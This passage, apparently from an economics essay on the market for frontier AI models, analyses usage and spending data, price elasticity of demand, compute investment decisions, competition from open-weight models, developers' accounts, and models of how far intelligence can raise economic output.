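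Mokski and Sarkar also tested whether use grew most where the models improved most. They grouped the tasks in GDPval, a benchmark of self-contained professional work, by department, and compared the gains from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 with changes in each department's frontier share. Across 19 departments the correlation was 0.34, which means benchmark gains account for about 12% (0.34 squared) of the variation in usage growth. The correlation is in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence, because with so few departments one at least this far from zero would turn up about 15% of the time even if there were no relationship.

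Non-specialists use frontier models too. The share of messages that the average user in a research department sent to these models was only 1.18 times the average business user's share. Engineering and IT departments used them more than administration and sales did.

Ramp's and OpenAI's figures are easy to reconcile because they measure different things over different periods. Ramp, which sells tools for controlling AI costs, counts tokens and dollars across many developers, while OpenAI, which sells frontier models, counts requests to its own. If the cost of a frontier request halves while requests rise 3.5-fold, spending on them rises 1.75-fold. OpenAI's figures run from April to November, which includes July, when token spending on Ramp jumped by 42%. Ramp's more pessimistic reports cover August to October. Where the two overlap, both show higher frontier use in the autumn than in early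 summer.

### Who buys, and for what work

Ramp finds that 1% of businesses account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic on its platform. Most of these businesses are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. If this 1% cut its spending by a tenth, the total would fall by 8%, and everyone else would have to spend 40% more to make up for it.

If spending per firm followed a Pareto distribution, these figures would put α at about 1.05, a heavier tail than in the most favourable case for frontier models considered earlier. That estimate doesn't measure how the value of tasks is distributed, because large firms spend more on everything. But spending per employee is also very unequal. In October the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI, while the median firm within the top 1% spent about $10,200. A reader of Ramp's newsletter suggested that some of the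 biggest spenders may resell AI inside their own products. Their demand would then depend on what thousands of smaller customers will pay.

The figures for the top 1% are also rather unstable. Ramp first gave July's spending per employee as about $7,400, then as $7,976 when more transactions came in, and finally as $9,873 after it added more AI vendors. A monthly change of a few percent in this group means little by itself.

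Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Their spending has fallen from its summer highs, though their usage is still rising. Spending is growing in customer service and support, whose share of the classified total rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, probably because firms are deploying chatbots. Kharazian expects fast, cheap models to suit this work. If so, AI could spread to many more departments without adding much demand for the most capable models.

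The capability of the models people use on the OpenRouter marketplace also differs by type of work. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) matched the marketplace's token usage to each model's score on the Artificial Analysis index. In late 2025 the models people used for programming had an average score of 0.51, against 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. The best model scored above 0.7, but 90% of tokens went to models scoring about 0.6 or less. The researchers conclude that for many uses, a frontier model's extra intelligence did not seem to justify its price.

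Customers did not reliably pay more for higher-stakes work. On OpenRouter, they paid an average of $1.40 per million tokens sent for search-engine optimisation (getting web pages to rank well) and $0.16 for legal work. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young companies building apps, so its "legal" category may contain little of what an established law firm does. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark score, yet generally processed less than half of the tokens, so the scores don't measure everything buyers care about.

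Anthropic has the best data on whether people choose a more expensive model for better-paid work. For a March report, Anthropic (2026) sampled one million conversations from one week in February, split between its Claude.ai website and its programming interface, which other companies use to build Claude into their software. It matched each conversation to an occupation and looked up that occupation's hourly wage. Opus was then Anthropic's most capable and expensive class of model. For every extra $10 of hourly wage, the share of conversations using Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points on the website and 2.8 points through the programming interface. On the website, people used Opus for 34% of software developers' tasks and 12% of tutors' tasks.

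Customers use Opus more for higher-paid work, but the effect is modest. For work that pays $50 an hour more, Opus's share is 7.5 percentage points higher on the website and 14 points higher on the programming interface, where customers pay by the token. Some of that may come from coding, which is well paid and is also what many people buy Opus for. An hourly wage is also a poor measure of the value of a correct answer, since the same programmer might fix a typing error or an outage.

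People also use more AI per conversation on better-paid work. In a June report from Anthropic (2026), a typical work conversation in the best-paid third of occupations used 2.07 times as many tokens as one in the worst-paid third. What people asked for accounts for about 44% of the relationship between wages and tokens, because an app takes far more tokens than an explanation. There are large exceptions. For example, pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens.

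### The Jevons paradox

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because people would find new uses for cheaper power. Many AI investors rely on a similar argument, that whenever the price of tokens falls, use will grow enough to raise total spending.

Whether it does depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in quantity bought for each one percent fall in price. Call the elasticity ε and the price p, and suppose

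quantity = A · p^(−ε)

where A is the size of the market. Spending is price times quantity, so

spending = A · p^(1−ε)

Halving the price of tokens multiplies spending by 2^(ε−1), where ε is the price elasticity of demand. That factor is 0.71 if the elasticity is 0.5, 1 if it is 1, and 1.41 if it is 1.5. People buy more tokens in all three cases, so growth in token use is not enough to tell whether spending has risen.

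After jumping 42% in July, token spending on Ramp grew by only 1.5% across August and September together. In October it grew by 1.65%, while the average price per million tokens fell by 21%. In November, Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, said that the Jevons paradox had broken over the previous two months (Freedom Bunker, *It's Very Clear In The Data*, 2026). His explanation was that a job needing an IQ of 120, as accounting might, gains enormously as models go from 70 to 115, but perhaps nothing as they go from 120 to 150. He also said that the lull might be temporary and that new models could end it.

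Frontier models' share of spending rose in October, when it should have been falling if firms had stopped needing better models and were moving to standard ones. Price competition is a simpler explanation for the slowdown. OpenAI halved its API prices for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September, and Anthropic also cut prices, according to UA.News' *AI token spending rose 1.5% in August–September*. Some firms also capped employees' budgets and sent easier requests to cheaper models.

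October's figures imply an elasticity close to 1. If spending is 1.0165 times its old level and the price is 0.79 times its old level, volume must be 1.0165 / 0.79 = 1.29 times its old level. For changes this large, the elasticity is best calculated with logarithms:

ε = ln(1.29) / −ln(0.79) ≈ 1.07

Simply dividing the 29% rise in volume by the 21% fall in price gives about 1.4, which would wrongly suggest that spending rose strongly. The table repeats the calculation for two other periods. Freedom Bunker reports Ramp's figures for the week ending November 15. The longer comparison uses Ramp's figures as given by an investor, Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*

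| Comparison | Spending | Token volume | Average price | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October against September | +1.65% | +29% | −21% | 1.07 |
| Week to November 15 against a month earlier | +12% | +27% | −12% | 1.9 |
| Longer run | 4.7 times | 11.1 times | −58% | 2.8 |

The last price change comes from dividing spending by volume. Tunguz reports a 43% fall, which would imply an elasticity of 4.3. Even without that discrepancy, an elasticity that moves from 1.07 to 1.9 within weeks can't be a fixed property of demand.

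One problem is that the average price depends on which models people choose to buy. Suppose a firm buys 50 million tokens from a frontier model at $2 per million and 50 million from a standard model at $0.50 per million. Its bill is $125. The next month it buys 30 million frontier tokens and 130 million standard ones, and the bill is again $125. The average price has fallen by 37.5% and volume has risen by 60%, so the formula gives an elasticity of exactly 1, even though neither model's price has changed.

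Demand would also have grown somewhat without price cuts, as firms found new uses for AI and models improved. If October's volume would have risen 15% anyway, lower prices explain a rise of only 12%, and the elasticity falls to about 0.5. Price cuts would then have reduced spending, but the underlying growth would have hidden the loss. New models can also use more tokens for the same job, which raises volume without more work getting done.

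A recent claim about OpenRouter has a similar problem. Kedrosky's *Chart of the Day* (2026) reports that spending there is flattening as the price elasticity of demand falls towards zero. But if prices are falling and nothing else changes, zero elasticity means that spending falls as fast as prices. Flat spending would imply an elasticity of about 1, unless growth from other causes makes up the difference.

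### Estimates of demand from marketplace data

Economists have tried to isolate the effect of price on use, most simply by comparing different models on the same marketplace. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, finds that a model with a 10% lower price is used only 0.5% to 0.7% more, an elasticity of about 0.06. This almost certainly understates the effect of price, because expensive models tend to be better, which attracts users.

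Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by studying open-weight models, which several companies can offer at different prices. Because the model is identical, differences in quality matter much less. They collected 32,539 daily observations, each recording how many tokens one company served on one model. They estimated the elasticity at 0.55 when they controlled only for the date, 1.08 when they compared companies offering the same model, and 1.11 when they also allowed for lasting differences between those companies. The last estimate has a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 1.5.

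These numbers describe demand for a single seller, not for the whole market. If one of two equal sellers cuts its price by 10% and gains 11% more use, all of it from the other, the seller's elasticity is about 1.1 while the market's is zero. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that the market's short-run elasticity is well below 1, and that price cuts are unlikely to raise total spending quickly. OpenRouter's software also steers many requests to cheaper sellers automatically, so some of the measured response doesn't come from customers' decisions.

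Consumers appear to switch even more readily. A Harvard Business School working paper based on card payments estimates that a 10% price rise cuts demand for paid AI services by 46%, according to UA.News' *Робоча стаття Гарварду*. The paper also finds that users increasingly treat ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as close substitutes. Much of the drop is therefore probably switching between services, so the figure can't be read as the elasticity of the whole market.

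Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) was an early attempt to find out whether new models draw new use or take it from existing ones, and the later paper extends it. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost one for one, while use of GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Anthropic's customers had upgraded, with little sign of additional demand. By contrast, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was cheap and fast but not a frontier model, seemed to enlarge the market when it arrived. These case studies cover the weeks around each launch, and a large new app joining OpenRouter at the same time could distort any of them. They still suggest that over a few weeks, a low price brought in more new use than a higher score did.

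Over a longer period, buyers have spent much of their saving on better models. The score of the median token on OpenRouter rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, while the average price per token stayed roughly the same. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as firms using price declines to buy better AI as well as cheaper AI, in a passage from a 2026 version of the research quoted in the newsletter post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. Firms may also take months to decide how to use a new model, so the response over a year could be much larger than over a day.

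The average price on Ramp fell by 41% between March and early September 2026. This may mean that upgrading no longer keeps up with price cuts, but the two datasets cover different customers, and rereading stored text has become a large part of AI use. Stored prompts made up more than 85% of the tokens used by agents on OpenRouter in August, according to Freedom Bunker. Developers charge much less for these tokens, so a growing share of them lowers the average price even if nobody changes model.

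Agents are the main reason to expect demand to pick up again, since software that works day and night could use far more tokens than people at their desks. Agents on OpenRouter used 7.3 trillion tokens a day in August, against 1.4 trillion for humans. But *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, with Kharazian, 2026) finds that firms on Ramp still use AI mostly during the working week. If use were even across the week, Sunday would account for 14.3% of their tokens. Its share fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card transactions.

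Both sets of figures can be right, because an agent that an employee starts on Tuesday morning adds to Tuesday's total. The most likely explanation for quieter Sundays is that employees still start most jobs and check the results, although a support chatbot would also get less use on Sundays if its customers were less active then. The first explanation fits Anthropic's June data, in which conversations in the best-paid third of work had 1.53 times as many exchanges with the user as those in the worst-paid third. Where valuable work needs that much attention, a firm's use of AI depends on its employees' time as well as on the price of tokens.

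## How large the market can grow and how much developers keep

Businesses spend far less on AI than on people. Employers worldwide pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages, a figure Patel used in his February interview with Amodei. If AI could do all the work people do, that total would be a first guess at the most AI companies could charge.

For existing work that guess is too high, because an employer gains nothing by replacing a $100,000 salary with a $100,000 AI bill. But it also leaves out things nobody can do today that people would pay a great deal for, such as curing Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic used a similar figure in the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public in November, estimating that the work of knowledge workers was worth more than $40 trillion in 2025 (quoted in Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic’s S-1*). Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO*, calls this an enormous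 opportunity but points out that it isn't the same as the revenue model makers could earn. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, or about 0.01% of the $40 trillion.

### Amodei and Patel on how much compute to buy

Amodei expects AI to become a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning a huge number of copies of a model that matches the best human experts. In February he guessed that this was one to three years away. Patel asked why, in that case, Anthropic wasn't buying far more compute. He said a real country of geniuses would justify spending $5 trillion, and that the geniuses could start their own companies or work on better AI if banks and drug companies were slow to use them.

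Amodei replied that adoption is separate from technical progress, and slower. Even a firm that wants Anthropic's coding agent has to get approval from its lawyers and security staff, then roll it out to thousands of programmers. Amodei thought trillions of dollars in revenue might arrive a year or two after genius-level AI, or possibly as long as five.

The delay matters because developers have to order data centres a year or two ahead. Anthropic's annualised revenue (its current monthly revenue times 12) was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. Two more years at that rate would bring it to $1 trillion at the end of 2027. If Anthropic ordered $1 trillion a year of compute and revenue grew only fivefold a year, it would have $250 billion of revenue. If the growth came a year late, it would have $100 billion. Amodei said that even $800 billion of revenue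 would mean bankruptcy.

Ordering too little compute is much less dangerous than ordering too much. A company that buys enough for $250 billion of sales when it could have sold $1 trillion loses a lot of business to its rivals, but it survives. So it can make sense for a company to order cautiously even if it thinks the optimistic forecast is more likely.

Patel objected that such caution fits better with the view that the geniuses are ten years off. Amodei answered with figures for the whole industry, which he said was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and tripling that every year. At $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, the 300 gigawatts he projected for 2029 would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year. This is a good answer to the charge that the industry is building too little, but it weakens the argument for caution. If adoption is late, somebody will own several trillion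 dollars' worth of compute without enough customers, even if it isn't Anthropic.

They also disagreed about how long the tripling can last. Amodei said that spending on training must level off because "at some point you run out of money in the economy". Patel replied that AI would make the economy grow, and called Amodei's argument a version of the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. Amodei agreed that the economy would grow, perhaps by 10–20% a year, but not threefold.

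The arithmetic favours Amodei. Suppose spending on compute equals 1% of world output and triples every year. It equals all output after t years, where

3^t = 100, so t = ln(100) / ln(3) ≈ 4.2

Even if output grows by 15% a year, spending that triples annually multiplies as a share of output by 3 / 1.15 = 2.6 each year, and rises from 1% to 100% in 4.8 years. If output grew by 50% a year, which no large economy has ever managed, this would take 6.6 years. World output is a little over $100 trillion, so 1% is roughly the $1–1.5 trillion that Amodei's figures imply for 2028. The tripling would then have to stop by about 2033, and probably well before, since spending would reach a tenth of all output after little more than two years.

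This limits spending on compute, but the amount of compute can grow faster than spending as hardware improves. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, assumes that the cost of a given amount of computing improves by 25% a year, or by 10% if memory chips stay scarce. With spending growing 15% a year and hardware improving by 25%, compute would grow about 1.4-fold a year. Models would keep improving, with help from better algorithms, but a tenfold increase in compute would take more than six years instead of two.

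### Why many copies give increasing returns

A developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as it has chips for. Epoch AI argues that this gives increasing returns to compute, so that twice the compute produces more than twice the output. Call the compute used for training T and the compute used for inference I. The argument rests on two assumptions:

- Running twice as many copies of the same model doubles output.
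- More training can replace some inference. With ten times the training compute, a developer can get the same output from 10^c times less inference compute. Epoch AI's earlier research puts c at around 1, with a lot of uncertainty.

Together they imply that

output = constant · I · T^c

If c is 1 and a developer doubles both kinds of compute, output quadruples. One doubling comes from running more copies, and the other from each copy getting more done with the same inference compute.

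Epoch AI doesn't expect this to continue indefinitely. Developers can usually trade training for inference over a range of only a few orders of magnitude. On any given task, the model also hardly improves beyond a certain amount of training, and after that extra compute only lets developers run more copies. Easy office tasks may have already reached that point, which would fit with firms making standard models their default.

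The formula also describes output, not revenue. Epoch AI assumes stable prices to keep the argument simple, but acknowledges that more output may lower prices and reduce the gains. How far prices fall depends on demand, which the formula leaves out, so we can add the demand curve used earlier for the Jevons paradox. If demand has elasticity ε, the price at which a quantity Q sells is proportional to Q^(−1/ε), so revenue is proportional to Q^(1−1/ε). The table shows what happens when a developer doubles its compute and output quadruples.

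| Price elasticity of demand | Change in price | Revenue compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −94% | 0.25 times |
| 1 | −75% | unchanged |
| 1.5 | −60% | 1.6 times |
| 2 | −50% | 2 times |
| 3 | −37% | 2.5 times |

Output rises fourfold in every row, but revenue keeps pace with compute only if the elasticity is at least 2. Ramp's spending data implied elasticities from 1.07 to 2.8, so they don't settle whether it is. Zhang and Zhang (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect a high elasticity in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*. When tokens get cheaper, firms redesign their agents to reason for longer and remember more, so each job uses more compute. Better models would also bring in new uses, raising demand at every price.

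Epoch AI's argument can also support Patel's side. Epoch AI imagines an economy in which AI systems make computer chips and use them all to make more. The stock of chips then grows faster and faster, and with c at 1, its growth rate doubles every time the stock and the training compute double. Amodei's ceiling would disappear because compute would be most of what the economy made. Epoch AI assumes that chips never wear out and that making them takes only compute. Amodei's guess of 10–20% growth is more believable for an economy that still needs land, energy and people.

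### The next-best model limits the price

Even if AI creates enormous value, customers will pay a developer more than the price of the best alternative only for what its model adds. Suppose a correct result is worth $100 to a customer, and the next-best model costs $1 a task. The leading developer can charge at most $1 a task plus the extra value from its model's higher success rate.

| | Leader's success rate | Next-best model's success rate | Leader's highest price | Customer's gain |
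|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80% | 75% | $6 | $74 |
| Only the leader improves | 90% | 75% | $16 | $74 |
| Both improve | 90% | 85% | $6 | $84 |
| The next-best model catches up | 90% | 90% | $1 | $89 |

The leading model's developer can collect the whole $10 of extra value if only its model improves, but the customer gets all of it if the competing model improves too. Returns to intelligence can therefore stay high for society while a developer's returns depend almost entirely on its lead.

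Open-weight models are the alternative that matters most for prices, because any company with enough chips can sell access to them. The engineer Sebastian Raschka measures their lag by finding when a closed model first reached each open-weight model's benchmark score. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports the results up to December 3, 2026. By that date, 93 days had passed since Claude Fable 5.1 reached the score of the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag was 64 days when Kimi came out, and it grows until a better open-weight model appears. Most leading open-weight models since 2024 were two to six months behind at release.

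The lag varies with the kind of work. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). In September, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, estimated it at 4.4 months based on the length of tasks models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware (*China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). The lag in months can also understate how much more valuable the leading models are. On the scientific research tasks discussed earlier, GPT-6 Astra succeeded almost five times as often as the best open-weight model then available.

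Open-weight models aren't always a cheap alternative, because the largest are too big for most firms to run themselves. In Mozilla's report, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the leader, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Developers of closed models received 96% of what customers spent on models through OpenRouter between May and September 2025, when open-weight models were already much cheaper. That figure is over a year old, and eight of OpenRouter's ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight. Still, it suggests that developers with a lead of a few months can charge a substantial premium.

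### Why a few developers might keep their margins

Amodei expects AI to end up like cloud computing, where three or four large companies make decent profits. A new entrant would need perhaps $100 billion and skills that few people have, and its entry would lower everyone's margins, including its own. Amodei also argues that AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do, since Claude, GPT and Gemini are good at different kinds of work.

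He referred to a model named after the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, in which each firm decides how much to produce and the market sets the price. With n equal firms selling the same product, the margin, meaning the share of the price left after the cost of serving a customer, is

margin = 1 / (n · ε)

where ε is again the elasticity of the whole market. With three firms and an elasticity of 1.5, the margin is 22%. The model suits industries where firms have to fix their capacity in advance, as AI developers do.

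A margin of 22% is much less than Amodei's illustration needs. In it, a company spends $50 billion running models that bring in $150 billion and another $50 billion training new ones, which leaves $50 billion of profit. A company that spends as much on training as on serving customers needs a margin of at least 50% to break even. Three identical firms would reach that only if the elasticity were 0.67 or lower, a level at which extra output reduces total revenue. With an elasticity of 2, which would let revenue keep up with compute, their margin would be 17%. Amodei's argument therefore depends much more on models differing from one another than on there being few developers.

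Amodei acknowledged that this could change if AI models learn to build AI models, because the skills that keep entrants out could then become available to everybody. He expected that only in the distant future and thought it would affect the whole economy at once. Patel thought it could affect AI first, because research ideas already spread between laboratories unusually fast. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic nevertheless plans to have AI build its own successors, and told investors that it would otherwise lose to its rivals.

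Competition also makes each AI model lose value sooner. In Zhang and Zhang's economic model, customers care how a developer's AI compares with its rivals', so every advance by a rival reduces the value of what the developer already owns. Developers have to keep investing to keep their position, which Zhang and Zhang call the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay where she is. In the same economic model, however, if data from users improves an AI fast enough, a small lead grows until one company has the whole market.

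Anthropic's sales fit the first half of this theory. Models less than six months old brought in over 80% of its third-quarter revenue, according to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1*, so the company gets most of its income from research it finished recently and will soon have to repeat. Much of that revenue came from customers who moved from one Claude model to the next, so an older model would not necessarily have lost 80% of its sales to rivals.

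If this continues, Matsuoka suggests, the cost of training a frontier model might rise from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to between $18 billion and $38 billion in 2030, while the cost of copying the previous generation's abilities falls towards $5 million. Frontier models would then sell to the minority of buyers who really need them. If premium prices hold while cheap ones fall, data centres bought in 2028 and 2029 break even when 10–17% of tokens sell at premium prices. If premium prices fall too and memory stays expensive, the requirement is 21–38%. Matsuoka thinks a share of 10–20% is realistic. These scenarios rest on assumed prices, but they show how much the industry's solvency could depend on the lead of its best models.

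History suggests that innovators keep little of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that they kept about 2% of it in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. If AI raised the value of knowledge work by a tenth, or $4 trillion a year, 2% of that would be $80 billion a year in profit for all the innovators involved, including chipmakers. Because the estimate is an average over the whole economy, an industry could keep more if its entry costs are very high, or less if rivals match its products within months.

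### What the developers' accounts show

In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) tested the idea that each model pays for itself even when its developer loses money. In Amodei's example, a model costs $1 billion to train, then earns $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run. The model makes a $2 billion profit, but its developer is meanwhile spending $10 billion on the next one.

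OpenAI's gross profit while GPT-5 was its flagship model did not cover what it had spent on research just before the launch. Sevilla and colleagues estimated OpenAI's revenue during those four months in 2025 at about $6 billion. Inference cost $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of about $2 billion, and salaries, marketing and administration used up nearly all of that. OpenAI had also spent about $5 billion on research in the four months before the launch. At $0.5 billion a month, gross profit would have taken ten months to cover the research, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three.

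Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that charging four months of research to GPT-5 is a rough method. Some of that research will also help later models, and some earlier research helped GPT-5. The running costs include serving ChatGPT's free users, who used 40–50% of OpenAI's inference compute in 2025 and may bring in money later through advertising.

Anthropic's accounts look far better. In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That left 85 cents of every dollar, up from 12 cents a year earlier. After marketing and fees to partners that resell Claude, it kept 66 cents. At least two thirds of its compute went to training, research and internal use. The table shows its results by quarter, mostly from Sacra's *Anthropic*. The first quarter's last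 two figures are the totals minus the later quarters.

| Anthropic, 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on previous quarter | – | 144% | 47% |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating profit | −$1.7 billion | $1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

A margin of 85% is far above anything the Cournot formula gives for three identical firms, so customers evidently don't regard Claude as interchangeable with its rivals. But scarcity probably explains part of the margin, since Anthropic told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its supply of compute. It also warned that margins may shrink as new hardware arrives ahead of the revenue it will support. OnlyCFO also adjusts for the short life of models. Counting half of research spending as a cost of sales would make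 the gross margin for the first half of the year 55.5%. The 50% share is arbitrary, but some adjustment of this kind is fair.

OpenAI is in a weaker position than Anthropic. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). Anthropic made a profit of 15% of revenue in the same quarter on its own adjusted measure, which leaves out share-based pay and some donations. The companies may adjust their figures differently, but that could hardly explain such a wide gap. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had barely changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026). Both companies sell frontier models, so capability alone doesn't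 determine revenue. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses that pay by use, while OpenAI serves far more free users.

Amodei's illustration of tenfold growth in 2026 has turned out nearly right. It would have taken Anthropic from $10 billion of annualised revenue to $100 billion by the end of the year, though he guessed that growth would slow somewhat. Sacra estimates that annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $65 billion in July and $80 billion at the end of October. If it kept growing at the pace of the last three months, about 7% a month, it would end the year at $92 billion.

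Growth slowed in the third quarter, and observers disagree about why. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's coding agent and other products is close to saturation. Mowshowitz blames competition and expects growth to pick up again. He says customers disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic's price cuts account for only about $600 million of lost revenue. The autumn figures fit Mowshowitz's explanation somewhat better, since Anthropic kept growing while OpenAI stalled. If demand for frontier models in general had run out, both should have stalled.

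Anthropic's revenue must grow a good deal more to pay for the compute it has ordered. Its commitments come to $895.4 billion, of which it expects to incur about $447.5 billion before the end of 2030, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. The portion due by then averages about $105 billion a year. In the third quarter, Anthropic roughly broke even with $1.72 of revenue per dollar of compute, so at that ratio it would need about $180 billion a year, 2.7 times its third-quarter pace. Only $69.8 billion falls due in the first 12 months, though, and Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. In February, Amodei described compute orders of this kind, large enough to need hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue but not trillions.

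World wages are nearly 300 times that $180 billion, so the size of the market won't stop Anthropic from reaching that figure. Its investors are counting on more revenue than that. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including shares it has promised but not yet issued, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). An investor who wants annual profits to eventually reach 4% of that price needs Anthropic to earn $60 billion a year, which requires $300 billion of annual revenue at a 20% profit margin.

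If Anthropic kept 2% of the value it created, which is Nordhaus's average, a profit of $60 billion would mean it created $3 trillion of value a year, or 6% of world wages. Every dollar customers spent on Claude would have to be worth about $10 to them and everyone else who benefits. OnlyCFO doubts that most customers have yet seen their sales or costs improve in line with their AI bills. Anthropic could make the same profit while creating less value if it kept a larger share, but then it would have to stay ahead of its closed rivals and the open-weight models three months behind.

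## Inputs that more intelligence cannot replace

How much a customer gains from a better model depends partly on what else the customer has. A builder with only one crane gains little from faster bridge designs. Economists call two inputs complements if each is worth more when there is more of the other. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gives the example of an air force, which gains little from extra pilots once it has run out of planes.

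Amodei guessed at five things that hold back even a very intelligent system:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells and animals grow no faster for a cleverer scientist, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theories outnumber the measurements that could choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even the best predictor can see only slightly further ahead.
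- People impose limits through laws, habits and the need to avoid harm. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

He expects most of these limits to loosen with time. Intelligence could find laboratory methods that replace animal experiments, build instruments that collect the missing data, or help governments run clinical trials with less delay. He writes that intelligence "routes around" the other inputs, although it can't get round the laws of physics. The value of AI depends most on how fast this happens, and the essay offers a biologist's informed guesses about the speed but no way to calculate it.

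Amodei adds in a footnote that AI's ability to build better AI will matter less than people imagine, because the same diminishing returns apply. A reader quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that the essay gives no reason for progress to stop near the level of the best humans.

### A formula with a ceiling

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the labour economist Ioana Marinescu have put the planes-and-pilots argument into a model of the whole economy. Their paper *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025) divides work into intelligence work, which a person could do remotely, and physical work, which needs a person or machine on site. Physical work therefore includes surgery and classroom teaching, however much thought they take. In *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, they compare the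 economy to a baseball batter, who would miss some balls even with an infinitely clever brain, because a batter's reach is limited.

Let P be the amount of physical work, I the amount of intelligence work and w the weight on physical work. Output is

Y = [w · P^r + (1 − w) · I^r]^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If intelligence becomes 1% cheaper relative to physical work, users buy about σ percent more of it relative to physical work.

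Suppose the weights are equal, both inputs start at 1 and only intelligence grows. If σ is 0.5, then r is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/I)

As I grows, 0.5/I shrinks towards zero and output approaches 1/0.5, or 2. The same thing happens whenever σ is below 1, because r is then negative and I^r disappears. Output can never pass

ceiling = P · (1/w)^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the intelligence | With 100 times | With a million times | Ceiling |
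|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 1.25 | 3.6 | 17 | 42,000 | none |

The ceiling rises steeply with the elasticity, σ. It is 2 when σ is 0.5, 16 when σ is 0.8 and 512 when σ is 0.9, so a modest error in measuring σ could make a minor technology look revolutionary.

The elasticity also affects what developers can earn. Suppose each unit of an input is paid what the last unit adds to output, as in a competitive market. With σ at 0.5, a tenfold increase in intelligence raises output by 82% but cuts the total paid for intelligence from 0.5 to 0.17. With σ at 1.25, the same increase raises the total from 0.5 to 2.2. If the elasticity is low, the AI industry's income could shrink long before output gets close to the ceiling.

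### What Kording and Marinescu assume and conclude

Kording and Marinescu set the elasticity at 0.6. Nobody has measured how easily intelligence replaces physical work, so they use the middle of the range, 0.5 to 0.7, that the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated for capital and labour in American manufacturing. They reason that capital is more like physical work and labour more like intelligence. The match is rough at best, since factory workers also do physical work and factory capital includes computers.

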